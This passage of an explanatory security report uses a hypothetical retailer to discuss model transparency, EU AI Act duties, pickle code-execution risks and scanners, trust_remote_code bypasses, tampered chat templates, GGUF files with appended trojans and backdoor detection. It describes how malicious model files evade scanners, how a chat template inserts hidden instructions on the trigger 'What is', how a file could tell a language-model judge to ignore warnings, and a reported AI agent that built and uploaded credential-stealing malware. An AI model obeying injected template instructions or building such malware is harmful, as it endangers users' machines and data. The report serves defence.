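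The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators, made several others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Effort also affected the scores, since companies that wrote their own reports for the index did considerably better. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven companies did so and that the researchers wrote the reports for the other six.

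Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. The index doesn't score security, but the gaps in data and usage information both matter for it. Without usage figures, outsiders can't estimate how many products a flaw would reach. Even if a company had a perfect data score, the source of a poisoned page could easily go undisclosed, because several data indicators cover only the five largest sources of a given kind.

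Companies disclosed more about their tests of abilities and risks. But Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests, and that only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model can score well on a question because it has already seen the answer, so the retailer should use published scores to shortlist models and then run its own tests.

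Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information either. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, spent two years examining leading developers. It found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Such developers are unlikely to be able to rule out a few poisoned pages in that data.

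Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. A full description of a safety filter would help people get around it, and an account of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. Training methods are expensive to develop, and competitors could copy them. Naming data sources can lead to lawsuits, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

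These reasons apply more to some information than to other information. A log of when a hosted model changed reveals very little, and a developer can show sensitive material to a regulator or an outside evaluator in confidence. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index's list, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do.

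### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can serve many purposes, to disclose some information. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the providers' main duties: prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Models released before the duties began have a transition period.

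The information about capabilities and limits is probably the most useful to the retailer, but assistant-8b's developer may not have to provide it if the model qualifies for the exemption. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the training summary should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest find out whether a developer may have used their content. A summary written for that purpose is unlikely to reveal a small amount of poisoned text.

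The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In late August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed training summary and, according to Mondaq, had not taken part in informal talks about compliance.

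In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab48 points out that a request doesn't prove that a company broke the law. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, so a company can now report a supplier that refuses to provide the required information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* mentions the channel alongside new tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

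### When a hosted model changes

If the retailer had rented a hosted model, the provider could replace the weights, compress them further, or change the filters around them, all under the same product name. The retailer's test results would then be for a model its customers no longer use. For example, if the old model had handled 300 hostile emails without a failure, the new one might still fail on some of them, even if it is better on average.

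Three of the index's indicators are useful to a customer here. They cover whether the developer explains how it numbers and retires versions, publishes a change log, and discloses how heavily it compresses the model that customers receive. If the provider offers a fixed version, the retailer should choose it and retest before moving to the next. If the service returns a version identifier with each reply, the retailer can log it, but has to trust that the identifier is accurate.

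The retailer can also check for itself by sending the same set of emails every month with the same settings. A model may answer the same email differently each time, so a single changed reply means little, and the retailer should compare failure rates instead. Say that 8 of 400 test emails got an improper refund approval last month, or 2%, and 24 did this month, or 6%. If nothing had changed, and treating the emails as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be

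SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of emails each month and p is the failure rate over both months, here 4%. This gives 1.4 percentage points. The observed difference of 4 points is almost three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 emails a month, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the same difference could easily be chance.

The retailer should send these emails directly to the model, because a test of the whole application would also pick up changes in the application's code. The comparison covers only the behaviour these emails test, so the retailer should also monitor real use.

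### Open weights or a hosted service

With open weights, the retailer can keep the exact files it tested, and nobody else can change them. Independent researchers can examine the same files and publish what they find. If they find a serious flaw, the developer can release a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded or repair the models derived from them. Each owner has to hear about the flaw, replace the model and redo the fine-tuning. Owners could try to repair the old copy instead, but Reese and colleagues explain that nobody can yet remove a backdoor without risking damage to the model's normal performance, or be certain that it has gone.

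A provider that hosts a model can fix a flaw once for all its customers, including those who never heard of the flaw. It can also watch for misuse across the whole service and block an attack that any one customer would miss. But a bad update reaches every customer just as quickly, and customers have to rely on the provider's account of most of what happened inside the model.

A developer that releases a model's weights may still disclose little else about it. In the 2025 index, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points for their open models, about ten points below the average for all 13 companies. IBM and AI21 Labs, whose models were also open, averaged 81. A retailer that wants to inspect its model would benefit from choosing one whose developer also documents the training.

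The better choice also depends on the retailer's staff. The retailer can gain a lot from having the weights if its staff can inspect the model, keep track of warnings about it and replace it quickly. If nobody would notice a warning for six months, a hosted model is probably safer, even though the retailer can verify less about it.

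## Scanning model files for code that runs on loading

A retailer that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model has to load the model's files, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. Some TensorFlow formats can also run code, but *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) cites a count in which 95% of the malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle-based files.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

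Pickle can save almost any object in a Python program, which made it a convenient choice for models. To load a file, Python runs its instructions on a small virtual machine. The machine has 68 possible instructions and a stack, a pile of intermediate results that instructions add to and take from. It rebuilds an array of weights roughly like this:

1. An import instruction names a function, such as the one PyTorch uses to rebuild an array. The machine fetches the function from the installed library and puts it on the stack.
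2. Other instructions put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the dimensions of the array.
3. A call instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function, and puts the result back.
4. A stop instruction ends the process, and the program receives whatever is on top of the stack.

The machine doesn't check that the function has anything to do with rebuilding a model. A file can name any function in Python or an installed library, including one that runs operating-system commands, and supply its arguments. The commands run with the same permissions as the program that loaded the model. Python's documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and that people should open only data they trust. Security researchers have publicised the problem since 2011.

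PyTorch still saves models with pickle by default, according to its *Serialization semantics*. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. About 21% offered no other format. Qin and colleagues applied a similar popularity threshold to repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in only 9.3%. New models therefore seem to use pickle much less, but people still download the older ones that use it.

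Some models in safer formats also come with pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of recent language models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 3, that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. The retailer could download weights in a safe format and also get a pickle file in the same folder that can run code when loaded.

### What a static scan does

A static scanner inspects files at rest. With a PyTorch model it works as follows:

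1. It identifies the file type and unpacks it. A PyTorch file is usually a ZIP archive with the pickle instructions in one small file and the weights in others, so the scanner can skip most of the 16 gigabytes.
2. It reads the pickle instructions in order without executing them.
3. It lists every function that the instructions import.
4. It compares this list with a denylist of forbidden functions, an allowlist of permitted ones, or both.
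5. It reports the functions that broke its rules, usually with a label such as "unsafe" or "suspicious".

ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist. When Kellas and colleagues gave it 84 malicious files, it missed nine, five of which called functions that weren't on its list. Its developers can add those functions, but they can't list every dangerous function in every Python library. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* makes this argument for using an allowlist instead. Under its criteria, a permitted function must not lead to code execution, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of loading.

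To build a machine-learning allowlist for its own scanner, Fickling, Trail of Bits inspected 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and kept the harmless imports. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The clean files also came from Hugging Face, which probably helped its score. In Qin and colleagues' test, Fickling wrongly flagged 99.5% of the benign files it scanned. They blame a default allowlist that permits only a few basic Python types, so they may not have tested the larger list that Trail of Bits describes.

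A more basic weakness of lists of functions is that the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named attribute of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but files for the popular YOLO image-recognition models use it to rebuild the model. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, most of them YOLO models, and found nothing malicious in any of them. ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan had flagged all 21. Ohayon and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the files Hugging Face labelled unsafe were false alarms.

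A scanner can reduce these alarms by examining what the code does. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a commercial scanner that finds models that run code when loaded, then analyses the code to decide whether it is malicious. The scanner can clear a model that Hugging Face labels unsafe, or flag one that Hugging Face labels safe. JFrog gives no error rates there, so a buyer can't tell how often the analysis clears a malicious file.

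Ohayon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise malicious files by the proportions of different pickle instructions in them, ignoring function names. On a second collection of files, it caught 93% of the malicious ones but also flagged about 39% of the benign ones. The proportions it had learned evidently didn't generalise well from one collection to another.

### Following what happens to an imported function

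Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, also analyzes how a file uses each function. It starts with the framework's own loading code, so it finds the same pickle instructions that PyTorch would. It intercepts these instructions before they run and steps through them in a simulated pickle virtual machine.

The imitation carries out routine steps but never runs a risky import or call. Instead, it creates a placeholder that records the requested function and its arguments. If a later instruction uses that placeholder, DITTO records the connection. Together, these records form a trace of what the file would have done.

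A full trace averages about 255,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads), so DITTO shortens it by working backwards from each risky step and keeping only the steps that contributed to it. This cuts the average to about 28,000 tokens. A language model then reads the shortened trace and judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else. For one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 recorded steps to two. One imported `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code, and the other applied it to a piece of text in the file. In the trace for a YOLO model, `getattr` fetched an ordinary part of the network, and DITTO did not flag the file.

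Shortening the trace contributed to this method's low error rates, reported earlier. When Qin and colleagues gave the language model the full trace, false alarms rose from 7 to 50 and the scan failed on eight files. DITTO took about 4.2 seconds per file, versus about 0.2 seconds for the older scanners, but the retailer could easily wait that long before loading a model.

The benchmark probably favours DITTO somewhat, because Qin and colleagues took 715 of its 1,051 files from their own study of where existing scanners fail. Those include files that Hugging Face had failed to scan and the 21 false alarms.

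DITTO's results also depend on which language model is the judge. Qin and colleagues used an open-weight DeepSeek model by default. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made no errors on the benchmark, while GPT-4.1 nano missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those 24 were demonstrations that ran a harmless command, such as printing a message, so the difference depends partly on what counts as malicious. It would matter little to the retailer whether the command was harmless, because there is no reason for a model file to run one.

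The language-model judge also makes mistakes. Over three runs, DITTO raised 20 false alarms, and in seven of them the judge's explanation described a harmless file while its verdict called the file malicious. An attacker could also put text in the file that tells the judge to ignore warnings. The default judge resisted one such attempt, which is too little evidence to rely on. DITTO gives the user the shortened trace along with the verdict, so the user can check the verdict.

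### Preventing the code from running

Hugging Face released the safetensors file format in 2022 to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, so loading it just reads numbers into memory. Independent auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues regard it as secure. However, the code for the model's structure has to come from elsewhere, usually an installed library. This is rarely a problem for common types of language model, but a researcher with an unusual design may find pickle easier. Safetensors also doesn't protect against backdoors in the weights.

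For files that exist only as pickle, a restricted loader runs the file's instructions but refuses any function that isn't on an allowlist. According to PyTorch, its restricted loader, called weights-only loading, has been the default since version 2.6 and permits only the functions needed to rebuild arrays of weights and some basic types. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 15.4% had at least one model that this loader would refuse. Some libraries therefore switch it off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so in its own loading function, so a user who follows Flair's instructions loses the protection, perhaps without noticing.

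PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate allowlist for each library. It reads the library's source code, starting from the definition of the model the user expects to load. It finds the types of object that the model can contain, then the types those objects can contain, and so on. It then produces one list of functions that a file may import and a much shorter list of those it may call. For Flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries.

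A replacement for Python's pickle loader then enforces the lists. If a file imports something that isn't permitted, the loader inserts a dummy object and raises an error only if code tries to use it. This lets a model load when it no longer needs the unlisted item, such as a record of training settings.

Kellas and colleagues compared both restricted loaders with two scanners on 252 benign and 84 malicious files. They counted a benign model as loaded only if its output on a test task matched its output without protection.

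| Tool | How it works | Malicious files stopped, of 84 | Benign files flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches its requests to the operating system | 44 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Reads the file and applies a denylist | 75 | 16 |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | Applies one fixed allowlist during loading | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Applies an allowlist for each library during loading | 84 | 51 |

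PickleBall loaded 201 (79.8%) of the benign models, compared with 157 (62.3%) for weights-only loading. It loaded 17 of 18 Flair models, none of which weights-only loading accepted, but only 15 of 51 models from the current YOLO library. Many of the YOLO failures occurred because files referred to the same function by inconsistent names.

The perfect scores against malicious files warrant some caution. Earlier scanners had found 82 of the 84 files, so the collection contains few unfamiliar attacks. Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 and concluded that it was harmless. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do damage, although they knew of no such attack on these loaders.

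Ohayon and colleagues point out that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so a compromised library would produce an allowlist that permits the attacker's functions. But an attacker who controls the library can already run code when the retailer starts it, without a model file. Their objection about upkeep matters more in practice, because someone has to regenerate the allowlist whenever the library changes. Generating one took a median of 14 seconds, but Kellas and colleagues first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand.

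Users are also more likely to notice when a restricted loader wrongly blocks a benign model, because the model doesn't load. If a denylist misses a malicious function, the scan looks clean and the code runs when someone loads the model.

### What happened when scanners didn't finish

Most comparisons of scanners count right and wrong verdicts. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from eBay published in August, also counts how often a scanner gives no verdict. The team built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped them into 145 families so that renamed copies of one file counted only once. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were benign, and the other ten were damaged files that the team deliberately left unlabelled.

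They ran ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit, an open-source scanner from the company Promptfoo, on every file. The table covers the 135 labelled families.

| Scanner | Malicious families flagged, of 70 | Benign families flagged, of 65 | Labelled families without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | None |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 48 malicious, 20 benign |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 10 malicious, 15 benign |

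ModelAudit missed no threats, but it flagged nearly everything, and 70 of its 130 alarms were correct, a precision of 54%. ModelScan had 100% precision and recall on the families for which it gave a verdict, but it left 78 other families unfinished, including the ten damaged ones. Timeouts can't explain most of these, because 95% of its runs ended within about 16 seconds and the limit was 60 seconds. Fickling's missing verdicts were for families it treated as outside its scope.

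ModelScan's real protection therefore depends on what the retailer does with an unfinished scan. If its download script stops a file only when the scanner reports a problem, the 48 unfinished malicious families get through and ModelScan stops 22 of 70, or 31%. If the script also stops every unfinished file, the same scanner stops all 70. Lan and colleagues' counts allow a comparison of several such rules:

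| Rule | Malicious families stopped, of 70 | Benign families stopped, of 65 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, with unfinished scans allowed through | 22 | 0 | 100% |
| ModelScan, with unfinished scans blocked | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| ModelScan first, then ModelAudit on whatever is unfinished | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Block if any of the three scanners raises an alarm | 70 | 60 | 54% |

Using ModelAudit as a fallback did no better than blocking every file that ModelScan could not finish scanning, because ModelAudit flagged all 20 of the benign families that ModelScan had left undecided. On real files, blocking would create more work for each attack it stopped. ModelScan did not finish scanning 218 of the 1,051 files in Qin and colleagues' benchmark, and the error rates they report imply that only about nine of those were malicious. The retailer would have to find another way to check about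 one file in five, which is manageable for a company that loads a few models a year but not for a platform that hosts millions.

The eBay files were synthetic, and about half the labelled families were malicious, a far higher share than on any public host. If one model in a hundred were malicious and ModelAudit's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 1%. But its false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary models, because many of Lan and colleagues' benign files used custom loading code. The malicious files followed known patterns, so catching all 70 is little evidence of how well a scanner would detect new attacks.

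### What counts as a false positive

Many of the benign eBay files contained instructions that could execute code but did nothing harmful with them. ModelAudit and Fickling flagged these instructions. Lan and colleagues counted the alarms as false because they had built the files to be benign, but point out that the alarms were still relevant to security. A bank that forbids any model file capable of running code would want all of these alarms, while a researcher who only wants to avoid malware would find most of them a nuisance.

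Published error rates for the same scanner can therefore differ widely. Kellas and colleagues reported that ModelScan wrongly flagged 6.3% of their benign files. Ohayon and colleagues tested it on nearly the same collection and reported that it wrongly flagged every benign file. They counted a file as malicious if ModelScan listed any issue, which probably explains most of the difference, although the two teams may also have used different versions of the scanner. Before comparing two error rates, the retailer should find out which of the scanner's messages each tester counted as an alarm.

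### Why a second scanner may add little

Suppose two scanners each miss 10% of malicious files. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% would get past both. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the scanners' mistakes are independent. If both rely on similar denylists, a function missing from one list is likely to be missing from the other. If the second scanner missed 80% of the malicious files that the first missed, the pair would miss 8% of all malicious files, hardly better than the 10% that one scanner would miss alone.

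In the eBay benchmark, adding Fickling and the other scanner to ModelAudit changed neither its detections nor its false alarms. ModelAudit had already caught every malicious family, so the benchmark couldn't have shown an improvement in detection. Qin and colleagues' results are more informative because their collection included seven malicious files that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all failed to scan. Running all three on those files would have raised no alarm. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) got 89% of their test cases past the best scanner they tested.

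A second scanner can still help if it works differently. On two further attacks in Qin and colleagues' collection, ModelScan finished scanning and found nothing, while PickleScan raised an alarm because it didn't recognise one of the imports. Fickling and ModelAudit also detected all 48 malicious eBay families that ModelScan had not finished scanning. But adding a restricted loader to a scanner probably helps more than adding a second scanner, because the loader can block a function that no denylist contains.

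### Deciding whether to load a file

The retailer can turn these results into a fixed procedure for every model it downloads:

1. Prefer a format that cannot run code. If the publisher offers safetensors, download that version and leave the pickle copies behind, so that no program can open them by mistake.
2. If only pickle is available, scan it before loading. Accept only a finished scan with no alarms. A crash, a timeout or an "unsupported format" message should block the file just as an alarm would, until a person or a different kind of tool has cleared it.
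3. Load the file with weights-only loading switched on, and check that the library hasn't switched it off. If the loader refuses the file, find out which function it refused before permitting anything.
4. If the file still has to be loaded without these protections, do it on an isolated machine with no network connection, passwords or customer data. Save the weights there as safetensors and copy only that file to other machines.

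The conversion in the last step drops the pickle instructions but keeps the weights, including any backdoor in them. The new file needs an entry in the bill of materials.

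## Checking the rest of a model repository

A model whose weights are all in safetensors can still be dangerous to load. Its settings may point to Python code that runs during loading, and its chat template may add instructions to every conversation. Other weight formats, such as GGUF, can also contain data that the loader never reads. A scanner that looks only for pickle files won't report any of these.

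### Settings that point to custom code

Hugging Face's transformers library contains code for common language model designs. A developer with a new design has to supply the code, usually as Python files in the repository. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json`, the main settings file, specifies which of these files the library should use. Like code in a pickle file, these files run with the permissions of the program that loads the model.

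The safeguard is the `trust_remote_code` option, which is off by default. When it is off, the library should refuse to run Python code from the repository. Turning it on amounts to running a stranger's program, so the retailer should do so only for a pinned commit whose Python files someone has read. If assistant-8b has a common design, the retailer won't need to turn it on.

Running the code on a test machine is a weaker check than reading it. The Hacker News reports that the password stealer behind the fake Privacy Filter repository checked whether it was running on a virtual machine. A test on one might therefore have shown nothing harmful.

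### When the safeguard checked the wrong thing

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. In July 2026 the security company Zafran described three high-severity flaws, which it had reported privately, that let a repository run its own code even with `trust_remote_code` off. According to The Hacker News, the library fetched a repository in two separate requests, ran the trust check on the settings from the first, and then loaded whatever arrived with the second. Custom code detected only in the second step therefore ran unchecked.

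Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes how this could happen. In one variant, the loader looked for a file name that the check ignored, so the malicious file could stay in the repository permanently. In another, the attacker changed the settings between the two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests. This worked only if the user was downloading the model for the first time. An attacker would find it very hard to time this for a chosen victim, but a brief change to a popular repository might catch someone who happened to be downloading the model.

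Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, closed these gaps by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, which is more relevant to the retailer's language model. Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged it by late July, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Security engineers call this kind of flaw "time-of-check to time-of-use". It can affect any process that scans one copy of a model and loads another. For example, the retailer might scan a repository on Monday, and its server might download the model again on Tuesday. To avoid this, the retailer should download the whole repository once, at a pinned commit, and scan that folder. Its program should load the model from that folder, with downloads from Hugging Face switched off.

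Pinning would have defeated the variant that depended on timing, because both requests would have returned files from the same commit. It would not have helped against a malicious file already in that commit. One variant also worked on folders already on the user's disk, so a local copy didn't protect users who hadn't updated the library. For users who can't update, the maintainers recommend searching the folder for unexpected Python files. The retailer can do this in seconds, since the folder for a model with a common design shouldn't contain any.

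### A malicious model without any weights

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. Its files contained a program that collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog investigated the model and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run sent the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face.

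The program could start through custom code named in the settings, two pickle files, or a chat template that tried to break out of the software that processes it. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickle files, and transformers runs templates in a sandbox that isolates them from the rest of the machine. But some servers run templates without a sandbox, and neither defence stops custom code once a user has turned on `trust_remote_code`.

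Five hours later, the same account published another malicious model under a new name. This one had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Anyone who loaded it with `trust_remote_code` on would still have run the attacker's code. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no stolen data from real victims.

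A missing warning from Hugging Face doesn't mean a repository is safe, because the scanner may have had no file it could assess. One case can't establish how often the scanning misses custom code. A warning also doesn't necessarily prevent a download. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a repository with pickle files that ran commands and collected sensitive data. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still access it.

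The program in the November case sent stolen data to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, so a firewall that permits all traffic to Hugging Face would have let the data through. ThreatRoundup advises letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking them from uploading.

### Tampered chat templates

The software that runs a model applies the model's chat template before every reply. The template is usually written in Jinja2, a language for filling in text. An ordinary template mostly adds markers that separate the retailer's instructions from the customer's message.

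A malicious template may try to run commands on the machine. JFrog knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF file made this possible, a flaw in llama-cpp-python that was fixed in version 0.2.72. A malicious template can also insert extra instructions for the model. Updating doesn't prevent this, because templates are meant to insert text. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that files with such templates pass Hugging Face's malware, pickle and commercial scans for the same reason.

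Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated the technique with instructions that take effect only when a particular kind of request arrives. The company reported it to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, whose software runs models on personal computers. Both left users to vet models themselves.

By November 2026 attackers were using it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes three models from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contained the trigger phrase "What is", which appears in many ordinary questions, the template inserted a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The retailer's agent can't run scripts, but a similar template could insert an instruction to issue a refund.

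This works much like a backdoor in the weights but is far easier to find, because the trigger and the instruction are both in a short program that a person can read. The best check is to compare the template with the parent model's. Say the retailer downloads a compressed copy of assistant-8b made by a stranger. It would extract the template from that copy and compare it line by line with ExampleLab's template from the original repository at a pinned commit. It has to use the template in the downloaded file, because Pillar Security found that a repository's web page can display a clean template while the file contains another.

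A difference isn't proof of tampering, since people also change templates to fix mistakes or support new tools. Someone should read each changed line, looking for sentences addressed to the model and for conditions that depend on particular words in the user's message. Normal conditions usually test who wrote a message or whether tools are available. Some legitimate templates include a default instruction, so the reader has to consider what the model would do if it followed an added sentence.

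The retailer can avoid much of this judgement by loading a GGUF model with a separate, reviewed template in place of its own, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) recommends. The comparison assumes the parent's template is clean, so the retailer should read that template in full once.

### Data after the end of the model

A GGUF file combines a model's weights, settings and template. It starts with a header and a table of settings, which includes the template. A second table lists the position and size of each tensor, an array that holds some of the weights. After some padding, the weights fill the rest of the file. Software that runs the model reads only the parts that the tables point to, so an attacker can append a program to the file without changing how the model behaves.

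A scanner can find such an addition by calculating where the file should end. If D is the position where the weights begin, oᵢ is the distance from there to the start of tensor i, and sᵢ is that tensor's size, then

expected end = D + max(oᵢ + sᵢ)

Suppose the weights in a 4-bit copy of assistant-8b begin at byte 6,000,000 and the farthest tensor ends 4,000,000,000 bytes later. The file should be 4,006,000,000 bytes long. If it is 4,017,470,000 bytes long, it has 11.47 megabytes that the model doesn't need. A few extra bytes may be harmless padding, but 11.47 megabytes is the size of the Windows trojan that Düzgün found in two models from the account Mir2k. The trojan would make up less than 0.3% of this file, so nobody would notice it from the file size alone.

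The trojan did nothing until started, and Mir2k used templates to instruct the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and run the trojan if a user pasted it into Windows. In one model, the trojan was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. The length check still works in that case because it doesn't depend on what the extra bytes contain.

The check won't find data hidden in the weights themselves, as in the EvilModel technique that researchers demonstrated in 2021. The safetensors loader rejects any file that the listed tensors don't fill exactly, so a file with appended data won't load. But a safetensors model keeps its template in a separate file, which the retailer still has to check.

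### A scan of every public repository

Düzgün, a developer who publishes on Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, reading 572,184 chat templates without running them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. Düzgün probably didn't download all the weights. The length check needs only a file's tables and total size, and 黃 notes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Düzgün's free scanner, gguf-radar, can check the beginning and end of a file remotely.

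The scan found five malicious repositories, the two from Mir2k and the three from timdedid, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The number of infected machines is probably much lower. Düzgün's article calls the downloads victims in its title but explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. After downloading a model, a user still had to paste the command or give an agent permission to run scripts before the machine was infected. ThreatRoundup adds that anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan without the template that started it.

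Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then changed them on the 26th. A user who compared templates on the 24th would have found nothing wrong, but the length check would have caught both models from the first day. This is a good reason to run both checks and to repeat them whenever the retailer moves to a new commit.

One person found these five with one tool on one day, and the true total could be higher. The scan couldn't include the credential-stealing models from 24 November, because Hugging Face had already disabled them. A few days after the scan, JFrog uncovered a campaign that used thousands of pages on Hugging Face and GitHub to lead visitors to malware. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the campaign included at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. Checks of templates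 and file lengths would find nothing in an empty repository.

Hugging Face disabled the five repositories soon after Düzgün published the results. Faisal reports that downloads had reached 2,807 by then. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed on 29 November that all five were disabled, but found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, by matching its SHA-256 hash to the one Düzgün had published.

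### What a 1% false positive rate would mean

Suppose a scanner caught all five malicious repositories but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 32,700 false alarms across 3,273,389 repositories, so only about one alarm in 6,500 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need around 2,700 hours to review them, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work.

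Scanning only the 226,310 GGUF repositories would reduce the false alarms to about 2,260, still about 450 for each real case. If the scanner covered all public repositories, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1.5 per million harmless repositories for half its alarms to be real.

A platform can get closer to this with exact comparisons. Many templates are probably unchanged copies of a few well-known ones, and a scanner can clear those automatically if someone has reviewed the originals. The retailer has a much easier task because it checks only one model. At the same 1% rate, it would have a 1% chance of a false alarm, which would take a few minutes to resolve.

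### Checking the support system's model

The retailer can apply these checks to its downloaded folder before first loading assistant-8b. An unfinished check counts as a failed one, as with pickle scans.

| What to check | Expected result for assistant-8b | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the folder | One complete download at the pinned commit, with later downloads switched off | Download the repository again and restart the checks |
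| Python files and other scripts | None | Read every file before loading anything |
| `auto_map` in `config.json` | Absent, and `trust_remote_code` is off | Find out why a common design needs its own code |
| Weights | About 16 gigabytes, in safetensors | Reject the folder if the weights are missing or far too small |
| Chat template | No unexplained instructions or trigger words, and no differences from the reviewed template in any later copy | Read each changed line, or load the model with the reviewed template |
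| Length of any GGUF copy | The file ends at its last tensor, apart from a little padding | Reject the file, or make a new copy from the original weights |
| Libraries that load the model | Current versions, and at least 0.38.0 for Diffusers if the retailer uses it | Update before loading |

Fine-tuning software usually saves new copies of the settings and template along with the new weights, so the retailer should compare these files with the reviewed versions again before deploying the fine-tuned model.

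## Testing model weights for backdoors

None of the checks so far shows how assistant-8b responds to a particular phrase. The retailer has to decide whether the model has a backdoor without knowing what would trigger it or what it would do. Ordinary customer emails almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so testing the model on them would probably miss a backdoor. Researchers have instead tried to recognise a backdoor from the weights, to search for the trigger, and to look for unusual activity inside the model while it processes text.

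### Classifying a model by its weights

Weight analysis treats a whole model as one item to classify, much as a spam filter classifies an email:

1. Someone trains many reference models, some clean and some with backdoors, and records which are which.
2. A program reduces each model's weights to a list of numbers, called features. These might include the average and spread of the weights in each layer.
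3. A classifier learns from the reference models which features go with a backdoor.
4. The classifier scores the suspect model.

Write φ(θ) for the features of a model with weights θ. A simple classifier estimates the probability of a backdoor as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ(θ) + b))

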